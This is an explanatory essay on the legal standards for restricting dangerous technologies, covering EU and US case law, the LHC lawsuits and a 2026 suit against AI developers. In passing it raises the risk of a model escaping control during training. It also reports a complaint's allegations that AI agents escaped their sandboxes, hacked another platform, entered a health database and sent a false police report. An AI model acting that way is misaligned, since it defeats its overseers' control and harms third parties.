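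Restricting access is a bigger step. The government might allow only approved laboratories to use Heron for virology, while everyone else received a version that refused such requests. It would need evidence that novices could defeat the ordinary safeguards, and that a workable plan would bring them substantially closer to a real virus. It would also have to consider whether anyone could download another model that helped novices almost as much. If so, restricting Heron would achieve little and might fail the suitability step. A restriction on every use of Heron would be harder to defend, because the experiment concerned only virology.

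A licensing scheme would require developers to get permission before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. The experiment on Heron provides little evidence about the other models, so the government would need evidence that its threshold identified the models with the dangerous ability. It would also have to explain why checks after release would come too late, which is easiest for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. The law would need clear criteria, which the French rule on foreign investment lacked, and a developer who was refused a licence should receive reasons and be able to challenge the refusal in court.

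The government would need by far the most evidence to ban the training of models more capable than Heron. Controls on release cannot prevent harm that happens before release, so the strongest argument for a ban would be evidence of such harm. For example, thieves might steal a model's weights, or a model might escape its developer's control during training. The government would have to show that better security could not prevent either. It would also need grounds for predicting that the next models would be more dangerous and that developers would not train them abroad. A court would weigh all this against the medicines, defensive software and other benefits that the country might lose.

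If hospitals and businesses already relied on Heron, withdrawing it would impose a heavier burden than delaying its release. Under a law like Denmark's, the government would then have to prove a more serious threat.

### If a mild measure fails

Someone who fears a catastrophe could object that a government should not start with the mildest measure when a single failure would be permanent. Tightening the rules after each failure works only if the first one is survivable. Mild measures may not prevent that failure, since a report about a stolen model arrives after the theft and testers may miss a dangerous ability.

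The necessity step already allows for this, because a mild measure that sometimes fails is less effective than a harsher one that does not. In the earlier example, an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing a million people, and a ban would eliminate the risk for $50 billion a year. If outside testing would remove 90% of the risk at little cost, it would still leave 10 of the 100 expected deaths a year, so the ban would pass the necessity step.

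The ban would probably be excessive, however. At $13 million a life, preventing those last 10 deaths is worth about $130 million a year, a small fraction of the ban's $50 billion cost. The annual chance of catastrophe would have to be about 4%, nearly 400 times higher, for the extra protection to justify that cost. But if testing did not work at all, a chance of about 0.4% would be enough.

A government that wants a severe measure should therefore gather evidence that milder ones fail. It could ask testers to examine models with known dangerous abilities and count how many the testers miss. This test is feasible now, whereas nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. The result would still not settle whether a ban is justified for someone who fears human extinction, because a larger possible loss lowers the probability needed to justify one. Taken far enough, this reasoning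 runs into the same problem as Hand's formula in *Dennis*.

Irreversibility, like the last-chance argument, is a good reason to test or license a model before its developer publishes the weights. It supports a ban on training only if training itself could cause permanent harm, or if nobody could keep the finished model secure.

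## How do US courts review government predictions of harm?

US law has no general threat test like the EU's. The evidence the government needs depends on the statute it relies on and the right it restricts. If a law restricts an ordinary business and affects no specially protected right, a judge asks only whether legislators could have had a rational reason for it. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that "rational speculation" is enough. A fear that EU judges would dismiss as hypothetical could therefore support an American statute.

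Agencies usually need more evidence, because they can use only the powers Congress has given them, under the conditions it sets. Two cases about toxic chemicals show how much the evidence required depends on the statute's wording.

### Lead in gasoline

In the early 1970s most American gasoline contained lead. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large doses or that cars emitted most of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children absorbed it from old paint, so researchers could not isolate the harm from exhaust.

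In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a danger need not result in harm, because a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He also held that the more severe the harm, the lower the probability the agency must show. This is close to Hand's formula in *Dennis*, applied to a pollutant instead of speech.

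Wright drew on a 1975 case about a company dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. Another appeals court had let the government act on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that swallowing the fibres caused cancer. That court gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote.

Under *Ethyl*, the EPA could rely on trends, suspected relationships and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not on "hunches or wild guesses". The judges studied the technical evidence closely, then asked only whether the agency's decision had a rational basis.

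The industry also argued that lead from cars had to be dangerous by itself before the government could regulate it. Wright replied that this was like asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen. AI developers might make the same argument, since a model's advice on growing a virus does no harm unless the person using it has materials and a laboratory. Under Wright's reasoning, a regulator could treat the model as one of several causes of a danger, as long as its contribution was significant.

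Much of this depended on the word "endanger". Another section of the same act applied only to pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which the court took to mean actual harm. The judges also showed "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the statute. Courts no longer owe agencies that kind of deference, but Wright also reached the same reading through his own analysis of the text.

### Benzene at work

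Four years later the Supreme Court was stricter with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The agency had lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence that benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but very little about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. It relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

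In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit by five votes to four, but no opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, held that the statute covered only significant risks and that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk to health.

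Under that standard, the agency must be more than 50% sure that the risk is significant, but the probability of harm can be far lower. Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling gasoline vapour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. He left the agency to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. He also let it err towards overprotecting workers by making cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

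OSHA may have had enough evidence to meet this standard. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most one death per 2,000 workers, half the risk in Stevens' second example. But OSHA refused to rely on the estimate and never found that the risk at 10 parts per million was significant. Stevens expressly declined to say whether the evidence could have supported that finding.

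The other justices in the majority had further objections. Justice Lewis Powell thought OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits, since the limit required investing about $266 million and would reduce exposure for only 35,000 workers. Justice William Rehnquist thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the agency to decide how much safety was worth paying for.

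A regulator that presumed every powerful AI model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise would repeat OSHA's mistake, unless Congress had put that burden on developers. It would also have to decide whose risk to measure. Stevens' examples measure the risk to one exposed person, which suits a factory but makes a rare disaster look small. If the AI system with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing a million people put only Americans at risk, each American would have roughly a 1 in 75,000 chance of dying this way over 45 years. Expected deaths across the country would total 4,500 over the same period.

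### When the government restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and judges examine a prediction of harm more closely when the government uses it to restrict speech. Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to a law that targets speech because of what it says, and the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a law burdens speech for some other reason, courts apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

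In 1992 Congress made cable companies carry local broadcast stations because it feared that the stations would otherwise lose their audiences and the advertising that funded them. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the law in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994). Four justices wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would actually reduce them. The Court sent the case back because the evidence did not yet show that local broadcasting was in genuine jeopardy. The government won with a fuller record in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997). The government can evidently meet this test before a harm has fully happened, if it has substantial evidence that the harm is coming.

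The Supreme Court gave California no such deference in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned the state's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that the First Amendment protects games as it protects books and films, and applied strict scrutiny. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. The state asked the Court to accept a prediction instead. The Court refused, holding that "ambiguous proof" was not enough because scientific uncertainty counts against the government under strict scrutiny.

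A year earlier, however, the Court had accepted a prediction with little direct proof in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to give foreign terrorist organisations "material support", including training and expert advice. A group of Americans wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US lists as a terrorist organisation, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The Court reviewed the law closely because it restricted them based on what they would say, but upheld it six to three. The majority accepted the government's view that even peaceful training could free up resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. It did not require proof that this training would contribute to an attack, and the dissenters thought the government had not shown that it would.

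The two cases came out differently mainly because *Humanitarian Law Project* concerned national security and foreign affairs, where judges think officials know more than they do. The evidence does not explain the results, since California had studies and lost, while the government's winning theory about peaceful training was largely an inference. Courts would probably treat a law to keep chatbots from disturbing children as they treated California's law, but they would be more likely to defer to the government on a law to stop foreign terrorists from using AI to design weapons.

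### What evidence did the government have against TikTok?

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. TikTok and some of its users sued. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), relying on the danger that China would collect Americans' data.

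They accepted four main pieces of evidence. TikTok collected detailed personal data from some 170 million Americans, including their contacts and, according to public reports cited by Congress, their precise locations and private messages. Chinese law let the government demand that data from ByteDance. China had spent years gathering large datasets on Americans for its intelligence services. US officials reported that ByteDance had declined to stop sending American users' data to China to train its recommendation algorithm, and that data sharing between the two companies would be hard to monitor.

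The government did not have to prove that China had ever obtained the data through ByteDance. TikTok mostly argued that China was "unlikely" to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court replied that the government had reasonably inferred from substantial evidence that China might demand it, and that TikTok had given no basis for rejecting that conclusion. The Court did not say how likely such a demand had to be.

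The Court gave two reasons for deferring. Legislators often have to forecast events before complete evidence exists. Citing *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court added that information about evolving security threats "can be difficult to obtain". The Court also applied only intermediate scrutiny, because concerns about data collection are unrelated to what people say on TikTok. That test does not require the government to choose the mildest effective measure, so TikTok could not win just by proposing alternatives such as limits on data sharing.

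The level of scrutiny may not have decided the result, since the D.C. Circuit (2024) had upheld the TikTok law under strict scrutiny. But the Supreme Court did not rely on the government's more speculative fear that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw. It based its decision only on the public record and stressed that the ruling was narrow. The government then repeatedly suspended enforcement until a deal put TikTok's US operations into a majority-American joint venture. These delays make the threat look less pressing than it did in court.

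President Trump tried to restrict TikTok in 2020 over similar concerns, but judges blocked the restrictions because the emergency-powers statute he invoked did not authorise them. Even with good evidence of a threat, officials need legal authority to act on it. In 2026 courts also had to decide how far to defer to officials who called Anthropic, an American AI company, a security risk.

### Orders against publication

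Judges demand the most evidence when the government asks them to stop a publication in advance (a *prior restraint*). In the Pentagon Papers case, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court (1971) ruled six to three for the newspapers. Its short joint opinion held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden", and each justice also wrote a separate opinion.

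Justice William Brennan would not allow any order blocking publication based on "surmise or conjecture". He required proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the sinking of a troopship already at sea. Even with that proof, he would consider an order only in wartime, or perhaps in peacetime if the information would set off a nuclear holocaust. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and could not say that it would.

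The government's burden was so heavy that Justice Byron White voted for the newspapers even though he was confident that publication would cause substantial damage. He noted that Congress had not authorised orders blocking publication, and suggested that the government could still prosecute the newspapers afterwards.

Eight years later, a judge did stop a publication. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government asked a court to block the technical parts. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted the order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

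Warren had statements from experts on both sides. Morland had used public sources, but the physicist Hans Bethe testified for the government that nobody had publicly described some of the design concepts in the article. Warren agreed with Bethe. He found that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many scientists.

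He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing weapons data. He also relied on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously harm press freedom, though later judges could correct the error, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. In effect he chose the option with the less bad worst case, as maximin recommends.

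Warren's reasoning is weak where it moves from a faster weapons programme to "direct, immediate and irreparable" damage. The article "could" help another country, but that country would then need years to build a bomb and a reason to use it. Brennan had rejected predictions that publication could or might do harm. Warren let the severity of a nuclear war make up for a long and uncertain chain of events, much as the justices in *Dennis* had done with revolution.

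No higher court decided whether Judge Warren was right. According to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret. The government dropped its case, an appeals court cancelled Warren's order, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. The Free Speech Center regards Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but the opinion doesn't bind other judges and is weak authority for blocking a publication today.

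### Are a model's weights and outputs speech?

If the First Amendment protects AI models, the government may need much more evidence to restrict them. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it does, and the answer differs for a model's outputs and its weights.

The case for protecting chatbot outputs is fairly strong. People use chatbots to learn about politics, medicine and history, and the First Amendment protects their right to receive information as well as a speaker's right to provide it. Developers also choose what their models will and will not discuss, somewhat as social media companies choose which posts to show. In 2024, the Supreme Court treated the social media companies' choices as speech.

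The argument against treating chatbot output as speech is that no person writes or approves each answer, and developers often cannot predict what a model will produce. In a 2025 case about a teenager who had killed himself after using a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that its output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' rights. Users' rights seem the better basis for protection, because without them the government could forbid chatbots to criticise the president on the ground that nobody had written the criticism.

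Weights are a harder case. Supporters of protection can cite court rulings on encryption software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to publish such software online. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that his program's *source code*, the version people write and read, was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Researchers likewise publish weights so that others can study and build on them.

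Opponents answer that nobody can learn an idea by reading a model's billions of numbers, the way a programmer can by reading source code. Training software sets the numbers automatically, and most people who download them want to run the model. One reply is that the law protects recorded music even though people cannot read a music file. This shows that speech need not be readable, but not that everything a computer can run is speech.

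The most useful precedent may be a compromise from 2001, when an appeals court in New York held that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did on a computer rather than the information it conveyed to readers. A judge could treat model weights the same way. Even a judge who thought that weights were not speech might apply intermediate scrutiny if a ban seriously burdened users' speech. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that a restriction on corporate control could impose such a burden, but admitted that it had no clear rule for when such burdens trigger closer review.

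### How the answer changes the evidence

The experiment on Heron, the hypothetical model, showed that Heron helped novices plan how to grow a dangerous virus, but it did not test Heron's safeguards or any laboratory work. If the US government restricted Heron, the value of that evidence would depend heavily on how a court classified the restriction.

| How the court classifies it | What the government must show | Is the Heron experiment enough? |
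|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress that does not affect speech | A rational reason, which may be speculative | Yes |
| Agency rule that does not affect speech | Whatever the statute requires, such as a significant risk | Perhaps, if the agency explains how better plans could lead to real harm |
| Restriction on speech for reasons other than its content | A real harm, supported by substantial evidence | Probably only with evidence about safeguards and laboratory work |
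| Restriction on speech because of its content | An actual problem, a direct causal link and no effective milder measure | Probably not |
| Order against publication | Nearly certain, direct and immediate grave harm | No |

The wording of the law would affect the classification. A rule that forbade models to explain how to grow a virus would restrict information because of its content, while a rule against releasing software that can break into hospital networks by itself would target what the software does. The government could therefore find it easier to defend a restriction aimed at cyberattacks than one aimed at biological weapons, even if the biological danger were greater. It could still defend the biological restriction on other grounds, because the First Amendment does not protect everything that helps someone commit a crime, and after *Humanitarian Law Project* a court might defer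 to a prediction about terrorists even under a demanding test.

If model weights are fully protected speech, courts may reject checks before release even though publication can't be undone, because judges are most hostile to restrictions that apply before publication. White's alternative, prosecuting the publisher later, would not bring the copies back.

A licensing scheme that let officials delay a release indefinitely would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to test a model and wait a short, fixed time before publishing its weights. The government would have to use that time to gather evidence of the harm, and would need a court order to stop the release.

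## What have courts done when asked to stop a possibly catastrophic technology?

Campaigners and residents have asked judges to halt a reactor, two space launches, a genetic experiment and a particle collider because each might cause a disaster. Nearly all lost, and in most cases the judge never decided whether the danger was real.

### Standing and injunctions

A US federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant causes and a court order could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications, because they expected it to capture their own calls with clients and sources abroad. An appeals court had ruled that an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception was enough. The Supreme Court disagreed,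 five to four, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". It listed five things that would all have to happen for the plaintiffs to be harmed, including officials choosing to target one of their contacts and a special court approving the surveillance. The plaintiffs had also spent money to avoid interception, for instance by travelling to meet people in person, but the Court held that spending to avoid a speculative harm does not create standing.

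In a footnote, the Court admitted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, and a year later it treated substantial risk as an alternative test. It has never said how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

A plaintiff with standing who wants an immediate halt must also satisfy *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it can injure whales. The lower courts had granted an order based on a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, and that the plaintiff must also show that it is likely to win at trial, that the balance of hardships favours it and that the order would benefit the public. The Navy pointed out that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine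 mammal. The Court did not decide how much harm the whales would suffer, because it thought the need to train sailors plainly outweighed that harm.

In 1986 the appeals judge Richard Posner had proposed a formula more favourable to people who fear a catastrophe. Let *P* be the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *A* the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses an order, and *B* the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants one. The judge should grant the order if

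*P* × *A* > (1 − *P*) × *B*.

Posner modelled this on Hand's formula, and as in that formula, a large enough *A* can outweigh almost any doubt. That result is hard to reach under *Winter*, which requires irreparable harm to be likely, however bad it would be. Someone who could prove that an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing a million people would probably fail the *Winter* test and might also lack standing.

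### The black hole cases

CERN, the European particle-physics organisation, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border to smash protons together at record energies. Some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that the collisions might create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such hole to evaporate immediately, but nobody had observed a black hole evaporating. Critics feared that one might survive, settle inside the Earth and gradually consume it. They also worried about *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

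A CERN study group found no danger in 2003, ruling out a threat from black holes on the assumption that they would evaporate. After critics questioned that assumption, a second group reported in 2008 and relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC can produce. It estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programmes on Earth without destroying the planet.

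This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Earth, whereas the LHC could make some slow enough for gravity to trap. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the problem in a separate paper. A black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth even at high speed, so the Earth's survival is good evidence that charged black holes are not a danger. A neutral one would pass through the Earth but stop inside a much denser star, such as a white dwarf. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which would not exist if dangerous black holes had been forming inside them.

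In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, and Luis Sancho, a writer, sued the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. They argued that the United States had helped to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) without an adequate study, and asked the court to stop US participation until the government produced one. They submitted statements about black holes and strangelets, while the government relied on the safety reports.

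Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* in September 2008, about two weeks after protons first circulated in the Large Hadron Collider. She ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act did not apply because the collider was not a "major federal action". The United States had paid $531 million of the collider's cost of more than $5.8 billion and did not control the project. Gillmor acknowledged an "extremely complex debate" among scientists but did not try to resolve it.

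Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By the time it ruled in August 2010, the LHC had been colliding protons at record energy for nearly five months. The judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not give Wagner standing. Even if it had, they reasoned, the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the missing environmental study, because CERN ran the LHC and the United States was only an observer on its council. This reasoning is sound, since an American study would not have stopped CERN from running the collider.

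Germany belonged to CERN and had a vote there, so a German plaintiff had a better argument that her government had some control over the experiments. A German woman living in Switzerland argued that the state's constitutional duty to protect life required her government to use its influence to prevent the high-energy experiments. Administrative courts refused her an urgent order, and in February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint (2 BvR 2502/08).

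The German judges also left the physics undecided, but they explained what kind of scientific case she would have needed. A critic had to engage with the evidence against the feared outcome at the scientific level of the field, and general distrust of physical laws was not enough. Even though the supposed harm was "the destruction of the Earth", she still had to show at least a hypothetically conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster. Otherwise, the court reasoned, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning.

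Few private citizens could show even a conceivable link when they have to argue at the level of a field as specialised as particle physics. This would be easier for AI, because prominent researchers are among those who fear a catastrophe and have published their reasons.

### Can a judge check the experts without knowing the physics?

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the American law professor Eric Johnson proposed that judges examine how reliable and independent the experts are, rather than dismiss such cases or pretend to understand the equations. A judge could ask whether the theory behind a safety assessment was well tested, whether the work might contain mistakes, whether the experts' shared habits of thought had led them to neglect a danger, and whether they had something to lose from an unfavourable assessment.

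Such a judge would have had reason to examine the LHC reports closely. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN, and a generation of particle physicists needed the machine for their research. The main argument about black holes had also changed since 2003, while the conclusion had stayed the same. CERN could answer that outside physicists had reviewed the report and agreed with it, and that a better argument makes the conclusion more credible.

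Johnson's concern about mistakes has a mathematical basis, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The probability of a disaster, *P*(*X*), depends on whether the safety argument, *A*, is sound:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such reports contains a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster when the report is flawed is one in 10,000. The overall chance is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. This formula is a good reason to distrust extremely small estimates, but it is a poor way to replace them because someone has to estimate the one-in-10,000 figure without any argument they can trust.

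Even a very low probability of catastrophe can mean many expected deaths. Physicists assessing an earlier American collider had put the chance of a strangelet catastrophe below one in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that with six billion people on Earth, that limit still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The figure was an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk, but as Kent argued, it did not by itself show that the experiment was acceptable.

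The main objection to Johnson's proposal is that it would apply to almost every specialised field, since the people who understand a large experiment usually want it to go ahead. A judge who disqualified them for that interest would have nobody left to ask. Their interest is a better reason to order an independent review than to stop the experiment. Ordering a review would resemble the titanium dioxide case, in which EU judges left the scientific question to the experts but insisted that they account for a problem they knew about.

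### Plutonium on spacecraft

In 1989 NASA prepared to send the Galileo probe to Jupiter with about 22 kilograms of plutonium dioxide to generate electricity. The shuttle *Challenger* had exploded during launch three years earlier, and anti-nuclear groups feared that another accident would scatter plutonium over Florida. They asked a federal court in Washington to stop the launch under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NASA had tested the plutonium's protective casings and published its estimates of the risk. Two days before the launch window opened, Judge Oliver Gasch refused to stop the launch, finding that NASA had considered the danger adequately.

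In 1997, opponents of the Cassini mission to Saturn also asked a court in Hawaii to stop it. Cassini carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide and would fly past the Earth in 1999 to gain speed. NASA put the chance that it would accidentally enter the atmosphere at less than one in a million, and predicted about 120 cancer deaths over 50 years if it did. The physicist Michio Kaku thought more than 200,000 people could die. If NASA was right about the probability, even Kaku's figure gives only about 0.2 expected deaths, so the disagreement over the death toll mattered much less.

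The Hawaii court refused to stop Cassini because it thought the plaintiffs were unlikely to show that NASA's studies were inadequate. Neither court estimated the risk itself. Under NEPA, a judge asks whether the agency took a hard look at the environmental effects. If it did, the agency may proceed even if the judge would have been more cautious. Both probes flew safely, but this is weak evidence that NASA's estimates were right, because the flights would very probably have been safe even if NASA had understated the danger a thousandfold.

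### A case the plaintiffs won

NEPA helped the plaintiffs in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) because the agency had barely examined the environmental risks. Scientists at the University of California had altered bacteria that normally help frost form on plants, so that crops treated with them would survive colder nights. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a field test in northern California. It would have been the first NIH-approved deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms. A foundation run by the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin sued, arguing that the bacteria might spread and even affect rainfall, since natural strains may help ice form in clouds.

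The D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the test. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had also written the *Ethyl* opinion on leaded gasoline, found that NIH had not seriously considered whether the bacteria would spread beyond the test site, the most obvious risk of releasing them. NIH had addressed that risk only with a brief statement that few bacteria were involved and that natural processes would limit their survival. The court did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. It also cancelled a wider order that had barred NIH from approving any other releases, so the foundation stopped only this experiment.

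Researchers went ahead with field tests in 1987, after further review, and found no harm. NEPA is meant only to make officials examine such risks, and the lawsuit had delayed the work until they did.

The same strategy would be harder today. In 2010 the Supreme Court told judges not to presume that a NEPA violation justifies an injunction, and in 2025 it told them to defer substantially to agencies on the content of their environmental studies. NEPA also applies only to federal agencies, so it might help someone challenge a federal decision to fund or approve an AI project, but not a company's decision to train a model with its own money.

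### The risk that remains

Germany's *Kalkar* decision (1978) concerned a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. A farmer who lived nearby had challenged its building permit. The court hearing the case doubted whether Germany's Atomic Energy Act was constitutional, because the Act allowed such reactors even though nobody fully understood their dangers. It referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

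The judges upheld the act. It permitted a reactor only if serious harm to life and health appeared practically excluded according to the current state of science and technology. As knowledge improved, the required precautions would become stricter. But the constitution did not require the legislature to rule out every danger with absolute certainty, because that would forbid almost any technology the state had to license. All citizens had to bear the uncertainties beyond the threshold of "practical reason".

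The court held that when the future is uncertain, the legislature and the government have to make the judgment, and judges should not replace it with their own. It did not assess whether the Kalkar reactor itself was safe. It added that legislators might have to change the law if new developments undermined its assumptions. The German collider decision built on this approach 32 years later.

An AI company could cite *Kalkar* to argue that some uncertainty is acceptable, but the Atomic Energy Act required the reactor's operator to show before construction that serious harm was practically excluded. Few AI developers could show that about their future models.

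### The 2026 lawsuit against AI developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

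The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts prohibit unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is unlawful, plaintiffs usually have to show that it breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege five unlawful practices, including the development of superintelligence and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve themselves.

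Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) offers two kinds of evidence, the first of which is recent incidents. It alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also alleges that agents acting without human control gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

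The complaint then quotes the defendants' leaders. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover.

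This differs from the LHC case, in which the people running the project insisted that it was safe. A company cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive as an ill-informed critic, and courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. But Altman's remark is more than a decade old, and Amodei's figure is not tied to a specific harm or timeframe. A court could admit such warnings as evidence without finding that they establish a danger.

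The incidents are stronger evidence of present harm, but they support a narrower order. Breaking into someone else's computer is usually illegal, although the statutes often require that a person did it knowingly. A judge persuaded by these incidents could order a company to contain and monitor its agents. To stop all development of more advanced models, the plaintiffs would have to connect the incidents to a much larger danger and show that development itself is unlawful or unfair.

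*Clapper* and *Winter* do not bind a California court applying state law, but plaintiffs there face other obstacles. Since 2004, a private plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a nonprofit can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff and resources to counter the practice. Before ordering a temporary halt, a California judge also weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Judges may refuse to use the law to settle complex policy questions that belong to legislators or regulators, and they could well treat whether to halt frontier AI as one of those questions.

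On 13 November, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled on the allegations.

### Protesters who plead necessity

Some opponents of AI have tried to bring its danger before a court by breaking the law and then claiming *necessity*, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on AI development, announced that two members would use this defence at a trial for blocking entrances and a road at OpenAI's offices in 2024. The group's reason was that OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone".

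Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. On 22 February 2025, protesters chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Kaufmyn's lawyer would plead necessity. The defence had subpoenaed Sam Altman to give evidence about the danger of AI, but a judge cancelled the subpoena.

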